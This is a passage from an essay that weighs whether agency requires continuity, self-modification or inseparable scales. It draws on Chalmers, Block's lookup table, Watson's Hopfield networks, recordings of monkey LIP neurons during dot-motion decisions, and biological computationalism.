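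Adding inputs helps, because what happens next can then depend on them, but it isn't enough. If we add a dial and a list of past inputs to a device that prints zero whatever number it receives, then by the simple definition the device also implements a program that tests whether each number is prime and then prints zero whatever the result.

Chalmers's solution is to require that the states have parts. In a combinatorial-state automaton, each overall state is a list of components, [S¹, S², …, Sⁿ]. Each component has its own region of the physical system, and the rules specify how its next value depends on the others. With 1,000 components that have ten possible values each, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ overall states, and the physical system has to be one that would move to the correct next state from any of them, which no rock will do by accident. In principle one can still cheat by having every component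 record the whole previous state. But such a system with only three components would triple in size at every step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size. Chalmers thinks that even this system shouldn't count as an implementation, and he admits that his definition doesn't yet exclude it.

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, responds with a weaker claim than Putnam's, which is that every open system, over a finite period, goes through the sequence of states in an automaton's run. One could then ask why the paths a system didn't take should matter to what is going on in it now. This is a good question about consciousness, since it would be strange if a pain depended on a connection that carried no signal at the time, but it is much less troubling for agency. We say a bacterium is steering partly because it would have tumbled sooner if the sugar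 had been running out. If its receptors were broken and it happened to follow the same path, it wouldn't be steering.

### A table with every answer

A lookup table can meet this requirement about other inputs and still seem not to be an agent. Take an agent that receives one byte of input per step, which can have any of 256 values, and let it run for 20 steps. A table that matches it needs an entry for each possible sequence of inputs:

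256²⁰ = 2¹⁶⁰ ≈ 1.5 × 10⁴⁸

The table also needs entries for shorter sequences, since it has to respond at every step, but these add less than half a per cent. At one atom per entry, the table would use about one per cent of the atoms in the Earth, and adding a 21st step would take more atoms than the Earth has. Suppose somebody nevertheless fills in every entry with what the agent would do. The table then matches the agent's behaviour on the actual run and on every run that might have happened.

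Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) uses a table like this to attack the idea that intelligence is just a capacity to behave sensibly. In his version, a team of programmers writes down every sensible conversation that someone could type in an hour, perhaps using the replies Block's Aunt Bertha would give. To answer a judge, the machine finds a conversation that starts with what has been typed so far and types the next line. Block says that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", and that all the intelligence on display is the programmers'. He compares it to Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones plays brilliantly, but his moves come from the grandmasters and his method from a comic book, so his play doesn't show that he is intelligent.

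Block doesn't think that all programmed machines borrow their intelligence in this way. If engineers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, the intelligence would be its own. The table lacks what he calls richness of information processing, though he admits that he can't say much about what that is. He also extends the example from conversation to a whole robot. An intelligent Martian could have eyes like a film camera, which deliver a finite number of dots in a finite number of frames, so in principle a table could cover everything that the Martian might see and do. He answers the objection that an hour's conversation would need about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries by saying that he is attacking a definition, so a merely possible counterexample is enough. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues instead that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes,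 shows its lack of intelligence.

Block was writing about intelligence, but the table is also a poor candidate for an intentional agent. Someone who learns that the milk has gone off leaves it out of her coffee, buys more on the way home and warns her flatmate. This one belief has many effects because it combines with different desires in different situations. Nothing in the table has such varied effects, since changing an entry changes only the response to one particular history. So the table contains no beliefs or desires in the functionalist's sense, even though whoever filled it in had both.

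A functionalist can agree with Block by requiring the right organisation among the system's internal parts as well as the right outputs. Behaviour alone, actual or possible, then can't strictly prove that something is an agent. This matters little in practice, because a lookup table for any long interaction wouldn't fit in the universe. A real machine that keeps responding well to new situations must be using a more compact method than looking up the answers.

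### Does agency depend on who is looking?

Dennett's intentional stance seems to lead to the opposite verdict on the table, since assigning it beliefs and goals would be by far the easiest way to predict it. Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting a system. From the physical stance, a strip of metal in a thermostat bends as it cools and closes a switch. From the design stance, the thermostat is a device for turning on the heating when the room is cold. From the intentional stance, we treat the thermostat as wanting the room to be at 20 degrees and believing that the room is at 18. Talk of wants adds almost nothing here, as with the cannonball. On Dennett's view, a system's inner organisation matters only because it makes predictions from the intentional stance work.

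Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that we can assess a system's agency only relative to a frame of reference. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, and they approach the question from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions earn it the most reward. They split Barandiaran and colleagues' definition of agency into four conditions and argue that judging whether a system meets each one requires somebody to make a choice.

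| Condition | What somebody has to choose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The system has a boundary | What counts as inside it | A person using a stick, which could be part of the person or part of the surroundings |
| It is the source of its actions | Which variables go into the causal model | An agent that shows up with one set of variables and not with another |
| It has a goal | What makes a goal meaningful | A broken thermostat that always sets 20 degrees, and so "aims" at 20 degrees |
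| It adapts | Which changes in behaviour count | A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs |

Their argument about goals has a mathematical basis. In inverse reinforcement learning, a researcher observes a system's behaviour and tries to work out what reward it is pursuing. But a reward of zero for everything makes all actions equally good, so it fits any behaviour. To get a more interesting answer, the researcher has to add a principle such as a preference for simple explanations.

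Abel and colleagues say that their case is purely philosophical so far. They have no formal definition of a frame and no proof, and they leave open how to choose between frames. They show that questions about agency need a frame, but it is less clear that the choice of frame is "arbitrary". When we choose a boundary, we choose which system to ask about, and there can be one true answer for the person and another for the person with the stick. Chalmers makes a similar point about computers, which run many programs at once, though an observer doesn't decide which ones. The result about rewards shows that behaviour alone doesn't reveal a goal. Someone who can look inside the system, or change its situation and see what it does, has more evidence.

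Another, more basic objection is that whether something is an agent shouldn't depend on an observer. Bacteria were steering towards food for billions of years before anyone existed to choose a frame of reference. Barandiaran and colleagues made the same demand when they required a system to mark itself off from its surroundings.

Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, try to separate what a system does from what an observer reads into it. They start from coarse-graining, which means replacing fine detail with a summary, as we do when we describe the motion of countless molecules by a temperature. Scientists do this to make systems easier to describe, but a system can also do it for itself. For example, when *E. coli* gets warmer, it turns down its genes for respiration before the oxygen runs out. It responds to the temperature, not to the individual molecules, whether or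 not a biologist describes it that way. If warmth stops predicting a lack of oxygen, the bacteria can evolve to weaken this response. Braitenberg vehicles, by contrast, are simple carts that can seem to pursue goals, although they contain no model of those goals.

Horibe and Suzuki find internal summaries in artificial neural networks too, but they distinguish these networks from organisms because designers assign the networks' objectives. This difference needs more argument, since one could say that natural selection assigned *E. coli* its response to warmth. Their distinction between the variables a system uses and those an observer uses is still helpful to a functionalist, whose claim is about the variables the system itself uses.

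### Agents at every scale

The biologist Michael Levin rejects the idea that there is one correct answer to what a system really is. In *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, he says that calling something an agent means proposing a way of dealing with it. We can rewire a clock, reset a thermostat, train a dog or talk things through with a person. He arranges such systems along a "spectrum of persuadability" and thinks experiments should decide where each one belongs.

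Levin applies this at every scale of the body. He says even small networks of interacting chemicals can learn and remember, and his laboratory treats cells and tissues as having goals and solving problems. So he would agree that living things involve agency at many scales, but he denies that agency needs living material. Cells contain the same kind of matter that engineers work with. He asks why only mutation and selection should be able to make minds, when engineers can use the same methods and add deliberate design. He isn't quite a functionalist, though. He thinks life and mind in organisms can't be adequately understood as running a specific algorithm, and that our formal models don't fully capture machines either.

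We can test Levin's approach, which is an advantage. If a chemical network responds differently after repeated stimulation, without anyone altering its parts, then training was the right tool for it. But this shows that the network learns, and a thing can learn without having goals of its own. Levin also argues that there is no sharp line in an embryo's development at which chemistry turns into purpose. That may be true, but chemistry and purpose could still be different, just as day and night are different without a sharp line between them.

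### A network that changes itself

In an essay in *Biological Theory*, Richard Watson, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, proposes a more measurable idea of agency. He argues that a whole can be more of an agent than its parts by getting better at resolving conflicts between them, accepting worse results now for better ones later. This ability belongs to the whole if it comes from experience that has changed the relationships among the parts.

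*The Effect of Hebbian Learning on Optimisation in Hopfield Networks* (Watson, Buckley and Mills, 2009) had earlier described a simple program that does something like this. It can be pictured as a large group of people having dinner at two tables. Some pairs want to sit together and others want to sit apart, and no arrangement can please everyone. People take turns to switch tables if the other table suits them better on balance. Eventually nobody wants to move, but the arrangement may still be poor, because improving it would require several people to move at once.

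A Hopfield network has the same structure. Each unit *i* has a state sᵢ of +1 or −1, which is its table. Each pair has a weight wᵢⱼ, which is positive if the two want to match and negative if they want to differ. The network's "energy" measures how badly the current arrangement satisfies these preferences:

E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ

The program works on two timescales:

1. Start with random states.
2. Update the units one at a time, setting sᵢ to +1 if Σⱼ wᵢⱼsⱼ is positive and to −1 if it is negative. Each change lowers the energy, until the network settles in a state that no single change can improve. This is the fast process.
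3. Meanwhile, change each weight very slightly to favour the current arrangement, so that wᵢⱼ becomes wᵢⱼ + δsᵢsⱼ, where δ is a small number. This is Hebbian learning, and it is the slow process.
4. Scramble the states and start again, but keep the new weights.

For example, suppose two people want to sit apart, so their weight is −1, but over 1,000 dinners they end up together 700 times and apart 300 times. If δ is 0.001 and there is one learning step per dinner, their weight rises by 0.4, to −0.6. Seating them apart has usually conflicted too much with other preferences, so the network now gives it less priority.

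Changing the weights can make any arrangement look good, so Watson and colleagues judged the results using a copy of the original weights. After enough learning, the network settled into the same state from any starting point. This state had very low energy according to the original weights, and under some conditions it was the best state possible. Without learning, the network would probably not have found it in the time available.

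Part of the explanation is that better arrangements tend to be easier to fall into, so the network visits them more often and reinforces them more. But this can't explain how it finds good arrangements it has never visited. The network also learns combinations that good arrangements share, such as a group of friends who nearly always do well together, and this makes it easier to reach new arrangements that contain several of them. In 2009 Watson and colleagues wrote that the principle behind this generalisation was still unexplained. The learned weights also produce something like the patience in Watson's later essay, because they can lead a unit to make a move that looks worse by the original preferences but leads towards a better arrangement.

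Nothing in the network sets a goal for the whole. Watson, Mills and Buckley show in *Global Adaptation in Networks of Selfish Components* that the slow changes to the weights are the ones each unit would choose if it were adjusting its relationships only for its own benefit. The scrambling is essential because without it, learning would entrench whichever arrangement the network reached first. The weights must also change slowly enough that they barely move while the states are settling. Buckley, Lewens and colleagues (2024), a group that includes Watson and Levin, suggest that spontaneous adaptive organisation may have sources other than natural selection.

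Self-modification has this effect in both discrete and continuous systems. Watson, Buckley and Mills (2011), in *Optimisation in 'Self-modelling' Complex Adaptive Systems*, found it in problems equivalent to colouring a map and sharing out tasks. *Neural coordination can be enhanced by occasional interruption of normal firing patterns* (2014) reports it in a network of spiking model neurons. Zarco and Froese (2018), in *Self-Optimization in Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks*, extended it to networks that change in continuous time.

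The network shows that an ordinary program can modify itself through coupled changes on more than one timescale. Its states change its weights, which in turn affect the states it will reach. The stored weights really do change and the program really does find better solutions, which is a reply to philosophers who would object that a computer can only simulate this process.

The network is a much less convincing example of an agent. The programmer chooses the problem and arranges the scrambling, and the network has no surroundings to act on. Learning also removes most of its range, leaving it only one state to settle into. The network changes its own constraints but doesn't have to maintain them. If the updating stopped, the weights would stay exactly as they were, whereas a cell has to keep replacing its enzymes.

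## Are decisions, perceptions and nerve signals continuous or discrete?

The case for the continuity claim is weak so far. Van Gelder's governor adjusts continuously but isn't an agent, and a swimming bacterium mixes smooth changes with sudden ones. Brains are a better test, because nearly everyone counts monkeys and people as agents and researchers can record brain activity during a decision. If a monkey made a decision in one sudden jump, at least this part of its agency wouldn't depend on gradual change.

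### Deciding which way the dots are going

Much of the evidence comes from one task. A monkey looks at a point on a screen while a patch of dots flickers around it. A percentage of the dots, called the coherence, move together to the left or right, and the rest jump at random. The monkey reports the direction by looking at one of two targets. The direction is easy to see at 51.2 per cent coherence, but at 0 per cent there is no right answer, so the experimenters reward half the choices at random.

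Psychologists usually explain such decisions with the bounded drift-diffusion model, in which the animal adds up noisy evidence until it has enough. Zylberberg and Shadlen (2016), in *Cause for pause before leaping to conclusions about stepping*, write the adding-up in two ways, which in slightly simplified notation are:

Δx = μΔt + σ√Δt · ε

dx = μ dt + σ dW

Here x is the evidence so far for one direction over the other. The drift μ depends on the coherence, and σ is the size of the noise. In the first version, time advances in steps of Δt, and ε is a new random number at each step. The second version is the limit of the first as Δt approaches zero, and W is a random walk in continuous time. The animal decides when x reaches a bound, +B for one target or −B for the other. Raising the bound makes decisions slower but more accurate.

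When the coherence is low, noise often determines the choice. Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024), in *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, fitted a version of this model to two monkeys' choices. For one monkey, the drift was about 13.4 times the coherence, and the bound started near 1. At 51.2 per cent coherence, the drift alone would reach that bound in about 0.15 seconds. At 3.2 per cent, it would add only about 0.2 to x in half a second. In the same time, noise would typically push x up or down by about 0.7, on the usual scaling in which the variance of the noise grows by 1 each second.

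The model describes behaviour, so whether anything in the brain works like x is a separate question. The favourite candidate is in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a part of the cortex that helps plan eye movements. Many neurons there fire more when the monkey is about to look at a particular region, called the neuron's response field. If experimenters put a target in that region, the neuron's average firing rate climbs while the monkey watches the dots, and climbs faster when the motion towards that target is stronger. This looks a lot like accumulating evidence.

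### Why the averages hid the answer

A cortical neuron fires irregularly, and a single trial yields too few spikes to show how its underlying rate is changing. Researchers therefore line up many trials and average them, which can hide how the rate changes within each trial.

Suppose a neuron's firing rate jumps from 10 to 30 spikes a second once per trial, at 100 milliseconds on the first trial, 200 on the second, and so on up to 1,000 on the tenth. The average over the ten trials rises by 2 spikes a second every 100 milliseconds. With hundreds of trials it would be a smooth ramp, even though the rate jumps on every trial. In diffusion, the random part of x goes up on some trials and down on others, so averaging cancels it out and leaves only the drift, which is also a ramp.

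Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015), in *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, tried to distinguish ramping from stepping without averaging across trials. They took 40 LIP neurons whose firing clearly differed between the monkey's choices and fitted two models to each neuron's spikes. In the ramping model, the hidden firing rate drifted and diffused until it hit an upper bound. In the stepping model, the rate started at an "undecided" level and jumped at a random time to a higher or lower one. Stronger motion could change the timing of the jump and the odds of jumping up, but not the three rates. The researchers gave the models the spikes and the motion coherence but not the monkey's choices.

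The stepping model scored better for 31 of the 40 neurons (78 per cent) on a measure that rewards good fit and penalises complexity. By the usual threshold, the evidence strongly favoured stepping in 25 neurons and ramping in 6. Both models reproduced the average firing rates reasonably well, but they differed more clearly on how much the responses varied from trial to trial. Stepping explained about 40 per cent of that pattern, while ramping fitted it worse than a flat line would have. The direction of the inferred jump also predicted the monkey's choice better than a plain count of spikes did.

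Latimer and colleagues cautioned that the brain might still accumulate evidence gradually. Different neurons might jump at different times on the same trial, so that the population as a whole ramped. Or other parts of the brain might accumulate the evidence and send LIP the result. They said that settling this would require recording from many neurons at once.

### A model that couldn't level off

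Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex"*, thought that older experiments already ruled out stepping. When monkeys can answer as soon as they are ready, LIP neurons don't hover at a neutral rate on slow trials and then jump at the end. When a sequence of shapes replaces the dots, with each shape giving a known amount of evidence, the neurons' firing rates move up or down a little after each one. If a neuron could jump only once, later shapes should have had less and less effect on average, because more of the neurons would already have jumped, but the effect didn't shrink in this way.

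They also thought the comparison was unfair. The trials lasted 500 to 1,000 milliseconds, but the monkey probably used only 70 to 300 milliseconds of the motion, and could have started using it at any point. The stepping model allowed a jump at any time, while the ramping model required a fixed start time. In *Response to Comment* (2016), Latimer and colleagues called these points interesting but not germane, since they had claimed only that stepping was the better statistical description for most of the neurons.

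The most damaging criticism concerned the minimum firing rate in Latimer and colleagues' ramping model. The model capped the rate but set no minimum above zero, so when the evidence pointed away from a neuron's target, the modelled rate fell almost to zero. Real LIP neurons level off at around 10 spikes a second, so every late spike counted against ramping. Zylberberg and Shadlen tested this by generating artificial spikes from the diffusion model itself. The published method correctly classified these as diffusion, with one exception. When they added a constant 10 spikes a second, the underlying process was still diffusion, but the method strongly favoured stepping.

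Latimer, Huk and Pillow (2017), in *No cause for pause*, fitted a ramping model with a floor and found that each model now fit roughly half the neurons better. Many of the neurons whose better-fitting model changed hadn't shown a classic ramp in their average responses. Zoltowski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons*, improved both models and found a similar split. They also noticed that the fitted noise was very large for many of the "ramping" neurons. A diffusion process with that much noise can jump from low to high in a few moments, so whether to call it a ramp or a step is partly a choice of label.

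Studies of other parts of the brain have left the same question unresolved. *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements* reports that about half of single trials looked more like ramps and half more like steps, although other evidence in the study favoured slow ramps.

### Hundreds of neurons at once

*Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates* explains that LIP neurons that share a response field don't sit next to each other, which made it difficult to record many of them together. Steinemann and colleagues used a new probe with thousands of contacts along a thin shank, 384 of which can record at a time. Over eight sessions with two monkeys, they recorded 1,084 neurons, between 54 and 203 per session, during nearly 18,000 trials in which the monkeys answered whenever they were ready.

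They combined the activity of each session's neurons into a single number that changed over the course of a trial. They chose the weights in several ways. One set gave the best match to a ramp, another captured the main pattern in the data without any hypothesis about decisions, and the simplest averaged the neurons whose response fields covered one of the targets (about 20 per session). All of these gave similar signals. On single trials the signal wandered, and traces from different trials spread apart.

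If this wandering is diffusion without bounds, its variance across trials should grow linearly with time, and the correlation between the signal at an early time s and a later time t should be √(s/t). In 5,927 trials with little or no coherent motion, Steinemann and colleagues found correlations close to these values after allowing for smoothing and noise in the recordings. The variance also grew, but more slowly towards the end, as expected when the rate has upper and lower limits.

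A signal that jumps only once can also pass these two tests. If it starts at zero and jumps up or down with equal probability, at a time equally likely to fall anywhere in the period, its variance also grows linearly, and the correlation between its values at an earlier time s and a later time t is also √(s/t). Latimer, Huk and Pillow had already found that a related analysis couldn't reliably separate ramps from steps in their data. The traces themselves are more convincing, since they pass through intermediate values instead of jumping from one level to another.

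The signal also behaved as a decision variable should. On trials that lasted at least 670 milliseconds, its value in the first few hundred milliseconds helped predict which target the monkey would choose and how soon. Later values predicted better than earlier ones, and once the later value was known, the earlier one added much less. (In a process that accumulates evidence, the later total already contains the earlier one.)

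So drift-diffusion now has good support on single trials at the level of the population, but this doesn't show that each neuron ramps. If 20 neurons each jump once, at different times, their average rises irregularly in small steps. *Cortical circuit-based lossless neural integrator for perceptual decision-making* describes a simulated circuit in which single neurons step while the population ramps. The evidence is also correlational, and reviewers asked Steinemann and colleagues to tone down the causal language in their paper. It is also unclear how far the result generalises beyond choices that an animal reports with one immediate movement. Zylberberg and Shadlen (2026) have begun to test this in *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations* by having monkeys signal first that they have decided and only later what they decided.

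The best reason to think that both sides were partly right comes from an experiment on rats. In *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions*, Luo, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained 12 rats to listen to clicks from the left and right, then turn towards the side with more clicks. They recorded from six brain regions, with around 300 neurons per probe in each session, and used a neural network to infer how the population's state changed. At first the clicks drove these changes. Later the state changed mostly through the population's own dynamics, in a different direction, and new clicks hardly affected it.

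Luo and colleagues interpreted the changeover as the moment when the rat committed to a choice. They built a simpler model in which evidence accumulates gradually up to a bound, and each neuron has one weight for the accumulation and another for what happens after commitment. A neuron's activity ramps if the two weights are equal and appears to step if the neuron takes part only after commitment. A single decision can therefore produce both patterns and everything in between.

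Their model has an abrupt switch built into it, so a good fit isn't enough to show that commitment is abrupt. They therefore checked it against behaviour. They could detect a commitment time in about 35 per cent of trials, and it varied widely between trials. In the 9,397 trials suitable for the test, clicks before that time affected the rat's choice, but the influence of later clicks dropped abruptly to zero. When they lined up the same kind of data by the start of the sound instead, the influence of the clicks seemed to fade smoothly, because averaging across trials with different commitment times had again hidden the sudden change.

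### Does perception come in frames?

A decision could be gradual even if the perceptions feeding it arrived in separate frames, like a film. In *Is Perception Discrete or Continuous?* (2003), VanRullen and Koch revived the old idea that perceptions do arrive this way. One of their examples was the wagon wheel, which sometimes seems to turn backwards in films because the camera takes separate pictures. Some people report the same illusion when they watch a real wheel in steady sunlight. In 2005 VanRullen, Leila Reddy and Koch found that the illusion was strongest when the pattern repeated about ten times a second. This would fit a brain that takes about 13 frames a second, because the pattern would move forward by 10/13 of a cycle between frames, which looks the same as moving back by 3/13.

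If the frames covered the whole scene, everything in it should appear to reverse together. Keith Kline, Alex Holcombe and David Eagleman tested this in 2004 by showing people two rotating patterns at once, and the patterns usually appeared to reverse at different times. They proposed that the brain's detectors for the two directions compete, and that the detectors for the wrong direction occasionally dominate. Attention might still sample each object separately, but those samples would not be frames of the whole scene, as in a film.

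Other researchers link the supposed frames to the brain's alpha rhythm, which cycles roughly ten times a second. Jason Samaha and Bradley Postle reported in 2015 that people with faster alpha rhythms were better at telling two quick flashes from one. Steffen Bürgers and Uta Noppeney found no such relationship in 2022, but Samaha and Vincenzo Romei found one on average in a 2024 meta-analysis of 27 experiments. Even if the relationship is real, it is weak evidence for frames, because a continuous process that runs faster would also separate the flashes better.

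In *All in Good Time* (2020), Michael Herzog, Leila Drissi-Daoudi and Adrien Doerig propose that perception has two stages. The brain first processes visual information unconsciously and almost continuously, with fine timing. A conscious percept then appears all at once, after up to 450 milliseconds. Their evidence includes an experiment in which a vertical line appears briefly, followed by pairs of lines that spread outwards. If the first line has a small sideways break, viewers see the break travelling outwards, even though the later lines are straight. If a later line has the opposite break, the two cancel out, and viewers can't report either one separately however hard they try.

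This could be evidence of a slow process rather than a frame. The level of water in a bath depends on what the taps did over several minutes, but it still changes smoothly. Tomer Fekete and colleagues raised this kind of objection to an earlier version of the two-stage theory (*In the Interest of Saving Time*, 2018). They argued that the data were compatible with continuous perception, and that networks of neurons couldn't replace their whole content quickly enough to deliver updates at the rate people seem to experience.

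Drissi-Daoudi, Doerig and Herzog published a better test in 2019. They found that two breaks combined only if they fell within the same window of time. Even breaks that were close together stayed separate if one window ended and another began between them. Slow smoothing alone can't easily explain this, although a continuous system with a sharp threshold might. The window also began when the stimulus appeared, so the windows don't seem to be set by a clock that runs independently of outside events.

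Most of this is about conscious experience and applies only partly to agency. A table-tennis player has to start the return before a 450-millisecond window would close. On the two-stage view, the nearly continuous unconscious stage presumably guides the bat, so experience could be discrete while control of action is continuous. Discrete experience would matter more on views that make conscious deliberation essential to agency.

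### All-or-none spikes and graded voltages

Single nerve signals seem discrete at first. A spike is a brief reversal of the voltage across a neuron's membrane, and a stronger stimulus produces more spikes, not bigger ones. *Neurodynamical Computing at the Information Boundaries of Intelligent Systems* (Monaco and Hwang, 2022) describes how this all-or-nothing response persuaded Warren McCulloch, Walter Pitts and John von Neumann, in the early years of computing, that neurons were binary logical devices. The neuroscientist Walter Freeman later called this view a "basic misunderstanding of brain function".

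One reason is that a neuron can fire at any moment, whereas a computer's circuits usually change state on the ticks of a clock. Another is that the spike itself grows out of smooth changes. In Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's 1952 equations, the voltage varies continuously but still produces spikes that are nearly all-or-none. Similarly, a chair rocks back if you tip it slightly and falls over if you tip it a little further, but its angle changes continuously in both cases.

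Some neurons hardly use spikes. The light-sensitive cells of the retina, for example, send graded signals, in which a larger change in voltage causes a larger change in the release of chemical transmitter. Textbooks used to state that in the mammalian cortex, small voltage changes in the cell body died out early in the axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's output, so only spikes reached the far end.

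Two experiments in 2006 changed this view. Yousheng Shu and colleagues recorded from connected pairs of neurons in slices of ferret cortex. When they made the first cell's resting voltage slightly less negative, each of its spikes produced, on average, a larger response in the second cell. The voltage change had spread along the axon and altered the shape of the spikes, and this affected transmitter release through calcium. Henrik Alle and Jörg Geiger recorded from the swellings at the ends of axons in the rat hippocampus. They found that voltage changes from inputs too weak to cause a spike still travelled several hundred micrometres down the axon and changed how much transmitter the next spike released.

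So the message from one cortical neuron to a near neighbour can combine a spike with a graded adjustment. The adjustment fades with distance, which makes it less likely to matter for long connections, and experiments in slices don't tell us how much an awake animal relies on it. (Neurons also affect one another through weak electric fields, which supporters of "biological computationalism" count as a further continuous influence.)

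Below the graded signals, there are countable things again. José del Castillo and Bernard Katz showed in 1954 that transmitter reaches a muscle in packets, which biologists now identify with small sacs called vesicles. If a spike releases m packets on average, and each is released independently with a small probability, the chance of exactly k packets is:

P(k) = mᵏe⁻ᵐ / k!

If a spike releases an average of 1 packet, it releases none about 37 per cent of the time. If a graded voltage change raised the average to 1.5, that figure would fall to about 22 per cent. The smoothly varying voltage changes the probability of an event that either happens or doesn't.

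The voltage across a nerve cell's membrane isn't perfectly smooth. It depends on ions passing through channels in the membrane. In 1976 Erwin Neher and Bert Sakmann recorded the current through single channels and found that it switched on and off in sudden steps. A typical open channel passes millions of ions a second. Thousands of channels together produce a curve that looks smooth because each channel's step is small compared with the total.

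### Continuous time, values and models

It helps to ask about time and value separately:

| Process | When can it change? | What values can it take? |
|---|---|---|
| A spike | At any moment, as far as anyone can measure | Nearly all-or-none |
| Release of transmitter | At any moment | Whole numbers of packets |
| A graded voltage | At any moment | Nearly smooth, down to the effect of single channels |
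| The population signal in LIP | At any moment | Graded, though it sums separate spikes |
| A conscious percept, on the two-stage view | Once per window | Possibly graded within each percept |

Most of the discreteness in the table is in values rather than in time. Nothing in it changes only at fixed intervals, as the state of an ordinary computer chip does, except conscious percepts on one contested theory. So if living agents have a kind of continuity that machines lack, it is more likely to be continuity in time than in values.

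A continuous equation can describe something that jumps. *Learning non-stationary Langevin dynamics from stochastic observations of latent trajectories* uses a single kind of equation to describe both ramping and stepping. The equation describes something like a ball moving on a landscape while noise jostles it. On a steady slope the ball drifts down, which is ramping. If the ball starts in a hollow between two ridges, it stays there until the noise happens to push it over one of them, which looks like a step from a distance. A fully continuous process could therefore produce the "discrete" steps that Latimer and colleagues found.

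A discrete model can also describe something that looks continuous. *Impact of correlated neural activity on decision making performance* (2012) treats a decision as a running count of spikes, where each spike from one pool of neurons adds one and each from a rival pool subtracts one. *Spiking Neural Models for Decision-Making Tasks with Learning* (2025) proves that such a count can stay very close to a drift-diffusion path. As the scale n of its basic model grows, the gap between the two grows no faster than the logarithm of n, while the random fluctuations grow roughly as the square root of n. Steinemann and colleagues likewise based their support for diffusion on spike times recorded to the nearest millisecond. No recording has unlimited precision, so none could distinguish a continuous process from one with sufficiently small steps.

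Model comparison also ranks only the models that somebody has written down, and adding a missing floor to one of them was enough to turn a large majority for stepping into an even split. The number of states an analyst allows matters as much. In *A sticky Poisson Hidden Markov Model for solving the problem of over-segmentation*, the same recording from a rat's cortex moves through a few long-lasting states if the analyst allows three, and flickers rapidly between states if the analyst allows eight. Such comparisons can still reject particular proposals about how a particular signal changes over a particular period. This is how researchers learned that a single jump from undecided to decided poorly describes the LIP population.

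If every signal in a monkey's brain turned out to be continuous, this would show how monkeys manage to be agents but leave open whether other agents could work differently. A single clear case of an agent that relies on discrete changes, however, would show that agency doesn't need continuity in that respect. Spikes and packets of transmitter come close to being such a case for continuity of value. A defender of the continuity requirement can reply that smooth voltages underlie the spikes, but those voltages depend in turn on channels that open and close abruptly. At whichever level defenders locate the smoothness, they need to explain why it should matter to whether the animal acts, given Chalmers's point that noise in the brain would swamp such fine differences. Whether a digital machine can make its steps small enough is a separate, practical question, but nothing in the recordings suggests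 that a monkey would stop being an agent if its voltages moved in steps too fine to affect what it did.

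## Can the brain's scales be separated, and how much does it change while it works?

The most detailed recent case that the brain's scales can't be separated comes from a theory of consciousness called biological computationalism. The neuroscientists Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru, who gave the theory that name, defend it in *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness*, published in December 2025. They argue from other people's findings and report no new experiment.

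Milinkovic and Aru think that brains compute, but not as laptops do. In their view, brain computation is hybrid, because discrete events such as spikes both depend on and alter smoothly changing voltages and chemical gradients. It is also "scale-inseparable". Someone can write a spreadsheet program without knowing how transistors work, because the processor offers a fixed set of instructions, and any machine that follows them will run the program. Milinkovic and Aru say that the brain has no such layer. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), they claim that the scales are so densely coupled that a change at one of them "alters the entire computation". Closer To Truth's *Malinkovic and Aru's Biological Computationalism* describes one of their examples, an enzyme called protein kinase A. The enzyme in effect compares a neuron's activity with that of the neurons it connects to, and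 the slow result can trigger a sudden change in the whole network.

Milinkovic and Aru trace both features to the brain's limited energy supply. The brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass and uses about a fifth of its energy, according to LMU's *Considering metabolism in cognitive models* (2025). They argue that an organ with so little energy to spare couldn't run separate machinery for each scale, so evolution reused the same machinery across scales. This plausibly explains how brains came to be organised this way, but it doesn't show that the organisation depends on energy being scarce. People may have built thick-walled houses because fuel was expensive, but the walls would work just as well if fuel were free. *Biological vs Artificial Consciousness* (2025), a blog post that accepts the other two features, also suggests that the metabolic limits may be incidental.

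The theory doesn't require carbon. In *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (2026), a summary for Research in Estonia, Milinkovic and Aru reject a "biology or nothing" position and say that new kinds of hardware might have the right organisation. Milinkovic has called the conditions "at best necessary" for consciousness. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), which defends a related view called metabolic physicalism, also allows for other materials.

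Scale inseparability is the part most relevant to agency, because it is supposed to describe how brains work in general, including how they control behaviour. The hybrid part is a version of the continuity claim, which the recordings of monkeys and rats did little to support. The energy part resembles the self-production claim but is weaker, since a phone that dims its screen to save its battery works within an energy limit without making any of its own parts.

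### How would anyone measure inseparability?

In a weak sense, two scales are inseparable if a change at the small one can make a difference at the large one. This is true of a laptop too, since a single faulty transistor can crash it. A more interesting idea is that the large scale can't be predicted on its own terms. Milinkovic and his colleagues use a measure of this from Lionel Barnett and Anil Seth called dynamical dependence. Let X be the detailed state of a system and Y a summary of it, such as the average activity of a few brain regions. In words and symbols, the dependence is:

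D = H(Yₜ | past of Y) − H(Yₜ | past of Y and past of X)

H is the uncertainty that remains about Y at time t. For example, someone might want to predict how many people will still be in a stadium ten minutes after a match. If the count so far predicts this as well as a list of who is sitting where, D is zero and the count forms a scale of its own. D is positive if the list improves the prediction.

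In a talk about the theory, Milinkovic reported that D was higher in people who were awake than in people under the anaesthetics propofol and xenon, while ketamine sometimes preserved or raised it. D was also high in the lightest stage of sleep, but lower in deep sleep and REM sleep. The REM result is awkward for a theory of consciousness because people have many of their most vivid dreams then. The results are also a poor guide to agency, because someone dozing off scores about as high as someone fully awake but does much less.

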